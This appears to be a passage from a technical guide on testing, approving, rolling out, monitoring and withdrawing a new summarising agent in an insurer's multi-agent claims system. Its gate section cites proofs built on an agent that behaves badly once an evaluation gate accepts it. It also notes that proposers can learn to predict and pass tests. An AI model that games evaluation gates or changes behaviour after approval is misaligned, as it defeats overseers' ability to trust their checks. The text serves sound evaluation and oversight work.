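*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using a reduced number of cases in such a calculation is only a first approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of failure differ from group to group. The insurer should also state whether a rate is per claim, per letter or per run, because a rate for one unit doesn't give the rate for another. The paper cites a published evaluation that reported failures on four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt.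 But users receive responses, and the published figures don't give a failure rate per response. For one of the flagged cases, about half the sampled responses failed.

Comparing arms is of little use for errors this rare. If an error is equally likely in both arms and occurs only once, it has a 50% chance of occurring in the newcomer arm. The engineers should therefore read the trace of every severe error to find out whether the summary contributed. For an error that the insurer can't tolerate even once in 1,000 claims, a control that blocks the action gives more assurance than any practical number of runs.

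### When a model marks the answers

The calculations so far assume that the engineers know which results are right. For the letters agent they will probably use an LLM as a judge, and its errors can be larger than the effect they are looking for. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, had one judge mark the same 100 replies four times at temperature zero, and it rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. An engineer who used the first pass for the baseline and the second for the newcomer arm would have measured an 11-point drop between identical sets of replies.

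Asking the judge several times helps less than it seems to, because its mistakes tend to repeat. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgements. If the correlation between votes were 0.5, ten votes on a letter would be worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent votes. The paper calculates the correlation separately for right and wrong answers, because otherwise a judge that accurately accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones would seem to have highly correlated errors.

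Steady errors are also a problem, because they make real harm look smaller. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good letters and 20% of bad ones. The observed pass rate is then

0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q)

where q is the true share of good letters. If q falls by five points, the observed rate falls by only 3.5 (0.7 × 5). A newcomer could therefore exceed a five-point tolerance and appear to be within it. The insurer should compare the upper bound with 3.5 points, or correct the scores first. *AgentAssay* describes the observed rate as the agent's accuracy multiplied by the judge's, which leaves out the bad letters that the judge accepts. Its practical advice is sound, though: use fixed checks where possible and average several judgements where not.

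The correction fails if the judge treats the two arms differently. Letters based on summaries may be smoother, and the judge may rate smooth letters higher even when they give the wrong excess. The engineers should mix letters from both arms in random order, hide which arm each came from, and have people check a sample from each arm.

### Limits that more runs cannot remove

An automatic approval rule is a gate, a procedure that always ends by accepting or rejecting a change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a program with a true score, which may depend on behaviour of unlimited length. It proves that no gate can be both sound (never accepting a change that is not an improvement) and complete (never rejecting one that is) for every possible pair of old and new programs.

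The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore always wrong about this program. The same problem arises when the task is to find one improvement in a list of proposals instead of judging each proposal. Even a randomised gate cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair.

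The result also applies to replacing one agent in a fixed group, because a single program can simulate the whole group. Moser and colleagues define success as strict improvement, but a new agent that did harm only if accepted would defeat a non-inferiority gate in the same way.

The theorems make three strong assumptions: agents may run without limit, a new agent's behaviour may depend on the gate's decision, and the guarantee must hold for every conceivable program. They rule out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate that rejects everything, for example, is sound. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, and Moser and colleagues state that the results do not rule out useful gates in restricted settings.

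They do not contradict the insurer's 5% error rate either, because that rate has a narrower scope. It holds only if the test cases resemble production and the summariser behaves the same way after approval as before. Although an ordinary summariser cannot consult the gate, its team sees which tests failed and rewrites the prompt until they pass. Moser and colleagues list such feedback among the ways a proposer can learn to predict a gate. The insurer should therefore hide some claims from the team and use fresh ones for the final test.

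Limits on running time and on the number of proposals make a sound and complete gate possible again, but only for the score measured within those limits. Moser and colleagues show how that score can mislead. An agent might be able to solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores zero. If each update makes the agent fast enough on one task to count and breaks another, then after five updates the test score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the agent can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five.

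Keeping the original version as a fixed baseline would not reveal the loss, because that version still scores zero under the same time limit. The insurer would face the same problem if several new agents in succession each improved the results of a thirty-day test but caused errors that appear in the third month. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the usual limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one.

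## Approving the release and measuring effects in production

Someone has to decide whether the summariser goes live, usually without conclusive evidence. The insurer should document the decision in an approval record so that someone who wasn't involved in the testing can later see what the insurer believed and why.

### The approval record

Suppose the engineers have fixed the faults that their tests exposed. The record for the corrected summariser might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

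| Entry | Summariser |
|---|---|
| Claim | With summaries on every claim, no incumbent breaks a requirement on its page or exceeds a tolerance within 30 simulated days |
| Incumbents covered | Fraud check, payments, triage, customer letters |
| Incumbents excluded | Intake, from everything except the Monday-morning run, because its only link to the summariser is the shared call limit |
| Design evidence | The summariser's account cannot change any field but its own. When engineers overloaded it, the incumbents still got their 450 calls a minute |
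| Test results | Fraud check, injury claims: 93% correct without summaries and 91% with them. With 95% confidence, the true fall is below 4.6 points, against a limit of 5. (One such line for each measure that decides approval) |
| Not established | Effects that take more than 30 days. Whether payments to wrong accounts are rarer than about one in 200 claims |
| Assumptions | Claims resemble last year's. Model versions stay the same. No other agent gains access to the summaries |
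| Conditions for withdrawal | A payment to a wrong account that investigators trace to a summary. A breach of any "must never change" line. A loss beyond a tolerance in the weekly audit |
| Decision | Names of the approver and of anyone who accepted a loss, with the date and the number of versions tested |

Each assumption behind the approval needs an owner and a way to detect when it stops being true. If the provider reports the model version with every reply, it is easy to check that versions have stayed the same. Checking that claims still resemble last year's is harder, and a week of storms could change them. When an assumption fails, the approval no longer covers the production system as it stands, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

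The record should include the number of versions tested, because a pass is weaker evidence after repeated attempts. A new agent whose harm equals the tolerance has about a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test. If the team submits six equally harmful versions, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

### What regulators require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets binding rules on similar decisions for investment firms that trade by algorithm. It does not cover an insurer's claims agents, but much of it has a counterpart in the approval record.

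| Part of the insurer's record | Counterpart in the trading regulation |
|---|---|
| Decision | A person designated by senior management authorises each deployment or substantial update. The firm records the date and nature of every material change, who made it and who approved it |
| Notice to the incumbents' owners | The firm tells the traders in charge of an algorithm, and its compliance and risk staff, about any change in how its systems function |
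| Assumptions about capacity | Once a year the firm tests its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months |
| Limits during release | Before deployment, the firm caps the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions held and the number of trading venues |
| Withdrawal | The firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders, and can identify which algorithm sent each one |

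Article 5 comes closest to requiring tests of a population of agents. It requires testing methods that ensure an algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions", which concerns its effect on a market with many other traders. But the firm must do this testing outside its production environment, and Article 5 sets no tolerance, number of runs or standard for imitating those other traders, so each firm has to work out what counts as adequate evidence. The regulation also covers live trading. *Article 16 Real-time monitoring*, as published by the FCA, the UK regulator, requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading for signs of disorder throughout the hours in which they send orders.

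The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends testing agents both individually and together. The joint tests should look for risks that emerge when agents collaborate, such as competitive behaviour or the effect of one compromised agent on the others. The framework also recommends realistic environments, repeated runs and varied data, and warns that old and new agents may be incompatible if an organisation has too many unmanaged ones. It doesn't describe a comparison with and without the new agent, or suggest how large a loss to accept. More detail may follow, since *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a notice from the digital ministry (MDDI), says IMDA is developing guidelines for testing agentic applications.

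IMDA suggests that organisations define triggers for a review, such as model updates, modified tools, a changed business context and degraded performance. Its examples do not include the arrival of another agent, though that could count as a change in an incumbent's environment, and the insurer should add it to its own list. IMDA would also allow a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements, but that would not be enough for the wording of the summariser's registry entry.

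### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many claims a mistake can reach. Each stage also produces a different kind of evidence.

| Stage | What the summariser does | What the insurer can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Summarises live claims into a store that no agent reads | Quality on current claims, cost, number of calls | How incumbents react |
| Limited release | Serves every claim in one region | How incumbents, staff and real claimants react | Effects that grow with volume, and problems with claims that the region rarely sees |
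| Expansion | Serves more regions in steps | Effects of volume | Effects slower than the steps |
| Withdrawal | Stops | Whether the incumbents return to their baseline | Errors that nobody has traced |

Shadow running is an excellent test of the summaries themselves, but it can detect almost no regressions in the incumbents. The fraud check never receives the summaries, so the trial can't show whether it would rely on them too heavily. Shadow running can also disrupt the incumbents if the summariser shares their account, because it still makes 250 calls a minute on a Monday morning, which could cause the provider to refuse the incumbents' calls.

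The engineers can extend the shadow run by giving the summaries to a copy of the fraud check and recording its decisions without using them. Like replaying a recording, this shows the fraud check's first response but little of what would happen next, because the live agent's decision determines how the real claim proceeds.

For the limited release, IMDA suggests restricting who can use an agent, or which tools or systems it can reach. In one of its case studies, GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding assistants to its own employees for work on low-risk systems and blocked connections to outside tool servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested an approved route to those servers. It then extended access to other agencies and later to contractors. AWS places a pilot stage between development and full production, with closer monitoring and a check that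 the agent is worth its cost.

Low-risk cases are a safe place to start, but they don't represent the full range of claims. If the insurer begins with burst pipes under £1,000, it will see no payment near the £5,000 limit and probably few long medical files. At least one later step should therefore add difficult claims, not just more claims. Each step also has to last long enough for three passes around the loop through claimants' replies. Each pass takes nine days, so a step takes 27 days and a four-step release takes 108.

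### An experiment with a robot arm

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a full sequence of these stages on upgrades to components of a single embodied agent. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm and had replaceable modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. No other agents were present, so the study provides evidence about release procedures but not about how existing agents respond to a new one.

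Each new version of a module first had to pass four checks:

- **Interface:** the rest of the system can still call the module.
- **Policy:** existing safety rules still cover what the module does.
- **Behaviour:** the module does not retry, stall or act abnormally more than expected.
- **Recovery:** the system can still stop the module and return to the old version.

A version that passed ran first in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then in shadow mode, where it received the same inputs as the active version but did not control the arm. After the new version was activated, a monitor could restrict it or restore the old version.

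For each module, Qin and colleagues prepared six harmless upgrades and eight with planted faults. They compared the staged process with two simpler policies over six rounds of upgrades and repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds.

| Last round, average | No upgrades | Install every upgrade | Staged process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
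| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The difference in unsafe activations between the last two columns is statistically clear (p = 0.003), but its size may be due more to the test than to the process. The researchers planted faults in eight of the 14 prepared upgrades (57%), and installing everything installs all of them. On these averages, the staged process kept about a quarter of the benefit of upgrading (1.9 of a possible 7.4 points), whereas the paper concludes that it kept most of it. Results varied so much between seeds that neither gain is precise.

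The initial checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and let all 18 harmless ones through. A separate experiment, which varied how strict the process was, caught every faulty upgrade but seems to have rejected 54–64% of the harmless ones, so a strict process can look very safe while blocking most improvements. The paper labels the 54–64% figure a false-accept rate, but its explanation and the perfect detection rate fit only false rejections.

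The results on shadow running are more useful to the insurer. Of the regressions that the sandbox and shadow stages detected, 40% appeared only in shadow. The sandbox missed modules that became prone to retrying, because the problem depended on live timing. When the researchers disturbed an activated upgrade with sensor noise, delays or unfamiliar objects, rolling back to the old version restored safe operation in 79.6% of attempts. The rest failed even though the tests ran in a simulator, which, unlike a real workplace, can reset an arm's position instantly.

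One of the paper's examples shows how an upgrade can break rollback. A new grasping module grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. Every action stays within the safety rules, but the rollback procedure relied on that check. The insurer's equivalent would be a summariser that replaced the original documents in the store, so the fraud check could not go back to using them.

### A rollout that woke an old program

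During a staged release, old and new parts run together in a combination that both the old and new tests may have missed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the losses this caused Knight, a stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight was adding code to its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market, to support a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

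From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

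The staged installation gave little protection because the orders that set off the fault could not arrive until the exchange's programme began on 1 August. That morning, Knight received 97 automated emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but it had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. It also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

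A population of agents can have the same problem. Suppose the summariser marks each finished claim "reviewed", using a field that the insurer abandoned years ago. Three of the four running copies of the payments agent ignore the field, but the fourth still has an old prompt in which "reviewed" means that a person has already checked the bank details. One in four payments on summarised claims would then be made without that check. To prevent this, the engineers should look for every past use of a field before reusing it, confirm which prompt and code each running copy has loaded, and send suitable claims through every copy at each stage. A simple automatic stop, such as one that halts payments when they outnumber approved claims, would limit the damage from unforeseen faults.

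### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

The insurer can measure the summariser's effect with an A/B test, which assigns claims at random to have a summary or not and compares the results. This works if a summary on one claim has no effect on any other claim. But claims in the same estate share queues, notes and a call limit, so a summary on one can affect the others. Statisticians call this interference, the effect of treating one unit on the outcomes of units meant to be untreated.

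Suppose the fraud check receives eight claims an hour and handles them one at a time. The summariser competes with it for model calls, so the more claims have summaries, the slower the fraud check works on all of them. If claims arrive at random and handling times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision:

average time in hours = 1 / (claims it can handle per hour − claims arriving per hour)

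| Claims with summaries | Claims it can handle per hour | Handling time per claim | Arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6.0 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Half | 9.5 | 6.3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| All | 9 | 6.7 minutes | 60 minutes |

In the A/B test, half the claims have summaries. Both groups wait in the same queue and take 40 minutes, so the measured difference is zero. But releasing the summariser to everyone would double the time, from 30 minutes without it to 60. The first half of the release adds only ten minutes and the second half adds 20, so a trouble-free limited release is weak evidence about a full one. The fraud check's page also needs a separate limit on waiting, because its current limit allows handling time to rise by a minute and the rise is only 40 seconds.

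Interference can also create an apparent benefit. If claims with summaries went to the front of the queue, they might take 20 minutes while the others took 40. The A/B test would show a saving of 20 minutes, but this would disappear once every claim had a summary, because none could then move ahead of the others.

Experiments on computer networks have the same difficulty, because programs that share a connection slow one another down. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) argues that this interference biases experiments on real networks at scale. It lists published A/B tests of algorithms that control how fast a computer sends data, and notes that the effect of interference on their results is unknown. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case closest to the insurer's, in which customers wait for a service that is temporarily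 short of capacity. It warns that ignoring interference between waiting customers may bias the analysis.

### Separate queues and alternating periods

One remedy is to randomise whole queues instead of claims, so that some queues get the summariser and the others don't. Each queue needs its own copies of the agents and stores, and its own call limit and investigators, so that a delay in one group of queues can't spread to the other.

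The main drawback is a small sample. Claims in the same queue share its conditions, so each queue counts much like a single run, however many claims pass through it. If the insurer has six queues and picks three at random to get the summariser, there are only 20 ways to choose them. Even if those three all do worse than the other three, a test based on the random assignment can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/20, or 5%. If it picks four of eight queues, there are 70 ways and the minimum is 1.4%.

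Separating a queue can also slow it down. If the insurer split the fraud check's capacity between two independent queues, each would receive four claims an hour and handle up to five, and the average time would rise from 30 minutes to 60 even without the summariser. An insurer that already runs separate regional queues avoids this added delay, but it still has to watch for leaks between them, such as investigators who help out in another region or claimants who move.

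The other remedy is a switchback experiment, in which the whole estate alternates between periods with and without the summariser, so no second estate is needed. According to *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms use switchbacks to test how they match customers with drivers, and the method gives more reliable results than ordinary A/B tests on shared networks. The insurer could pair consecutive Mondays, toss a coin to decide which of the two has the summariser, and do the same for the other days of the week, so that a busy weekday doesn't fall mostly in periods with the summariser or mostly in periods without it.

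The weakness of a switchback is carry-over, where one period affects the next. When the engineers turn the summariser off at midnight, any queue that has built up is still there. If the queue takes six hours to clear, they could discard the first six hours of each period. That loses a quarter of the data with one-day periods and three-quarters with eight-hour ones. One-week periods would lose less than 4%, but an eight-week experiment would then contain only eight periods.

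Li and colleagues find that the standard analysis of switchbacks uses the data inefficiently, and that a mathematical model of the queue can make the estimates substantially more accurate. With their model, a test that randomises individual customers can also estimate how a small change in policy would affect everyone, without fixing the length of the periods in advance. Both methods depend on the queue behaving as modelled. The estimated effect of a small change can also be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. In the insurer's example, extrapolating from the rate at which the delay starts to increase, when no claims have summaries, would predict a delay of 15 minutes from a full release, but the true delay is 30 minutes.

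Some carry-over never clears, because the nightly job copies Monday's summaries into claimants' notes and the payments agent still retrieves them on Tuesday, when the summariser is off. If these notes lower the payments agent's accuracy equally on days with the summariser on and days with it off, the measured effect is zero, just as in the A/B test. The insurer can use a switchback to measure fast effects, such as waiting times, refused calls and skipped searches, but it needs separate queues with separate notes to measure effects that pass through stored notes.

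### Watching for slow change

Live claims have no known correct decision to compare against, so monitoring depends on people checking a sample. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of its IT agent's automatic actions every two weeks. Dayos allows automatic actions only when it can reverse them. The insurer should audit more often, because it may not recover money paid on a fraudulent claim. Its sample should include claims that triage sent straight to payment, because the fraud-check agent's statistics won't include fraudulent claims it never received.

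Suppose investigators recheck 100 randomly chosen fraud-check decisions each week. If the true accuracy is 93%, the accuracy they measure each week has a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations below 93% rarely goes off by mistake, but if accuracy fell permanently by 2.6 points, the alarm would take about 44 weeks on average to go off.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, notices small lasting changes sooner by adding up the shortfalls:

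S_now = max(0, S_last week + 93 − this week's score − 1.3)

The allowance of 1.3 points, half a standard deviation, keeps ordinary bad weeks from adding up. A score of 89%, for example, adds 2.7 points to the sum. An alarm set at 12.8 points, or five standard deviations, detects the same fall in about ten weeks on average, with a similarly low rate of false alarms. Ten weeks may still be too long, and the only way to shorten the delay much without causing more false alarms is to audit more claims.

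An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. To narrow down the cause, the engineers can rerun the old static tests every night. These tests could not detect the summariser's effect before release, but they are useful now because they hold an incumbent's inputs and surroundings constant. If the fraud check does worse on these fixed cases, the agent itself has probably changed, perhaps because the provider updated its model. If it does worse only on live claims, its inputs or surroundings have changed. The summariser is then one possible cause, along with storms, new kinds of fraud and any other agent added in the meantime.

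Keeping the summariser out of one region after the full release further helps separate its effects from those of storms and model updates, which affect that region too. That region misses any benefit from the summaries, so the insurer needs to decide how long to withhold them.

Sometimes more than one cause is responsible. Suppose the provider announces a new model version, and the engineers test the old and new versions, each with and without the summariser.

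| Fraud check accuracy (illustrative) | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the summariser | 93% | 90% |
| With the summariser | 92% | 85% |

The summariser causes a one-point loss with the old model, and the update causes a three-point loss without the summariser. Together they cause an eight-point loss, so half the loss comes from the combination. Perhaps the new model relies more on summaries and opens fewer documents. The insurer had good reason to approve the summariser with the old model, but that approval doesn't extend to the new one. The engineers should run all four arms before they switch, because the provider may withdraw the old model and make the comparison impossible.

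### Withdrawing an agent does not withdraw its work

AWS recommends two procedures for taking agents out of service. An emergency switch revokes an agent's permissions and halts it immediately, while a planned retirement also removes its resources, updates the inventory and notifies dependent systems. Neither procedure corrects what the agent has already written. If the summariser has produced 1,000 summaries a week for 12 weeks, it leaves 12,000 in the claim records. Its text has also reached claimants' notes and other agents' letters.

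Switching the summariser off also causes changes. The 500 simple claims a week that triage had been sending down the fast track go back to the fraud check, which may have lost the capacity to handle them. Triage may stop altogether if it waits for a summary before acting. The insurer should rehearse the withdrawal before release by running the estate with the summariser for 30 simulated days, then without it for another 30. Any difference from the baseline that persists after the removal comes from changes the summariser left behind.

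Restoring last quarter's database would erase the summaries along with three months of genuine claims and payments, so the engineers need to find and remove only the summariser's text. This is practical only if every entry has carried a label from the start, naming the agent and version that wrote it and the entries it drew on. The nightly job has to copy the label along with the text, and an agent that uses a summary in its own note has to record that it did so. If an agent rewrites the information without a label, a search for the summariser's name will miss it.

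The engineers should hide the labelled entries from the agents and keep a protected copy, because investigators will need to see what each agent read. IMDA similarly recommends protecting records of failures from deletion. The insurer can then rebuild the affected notes from the original documents and recheck the decisions that relied on summaries, starting with payments and cleared fraud cases.

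Letters that claimants have already received are harder to correct. If a letter stated the wrong excess, the insurer can hide its own copy, but the claimant may attach the original to a reply months later. Intake will file it as a new, unlabelled document, and the agents can pick up the wrong figure again.
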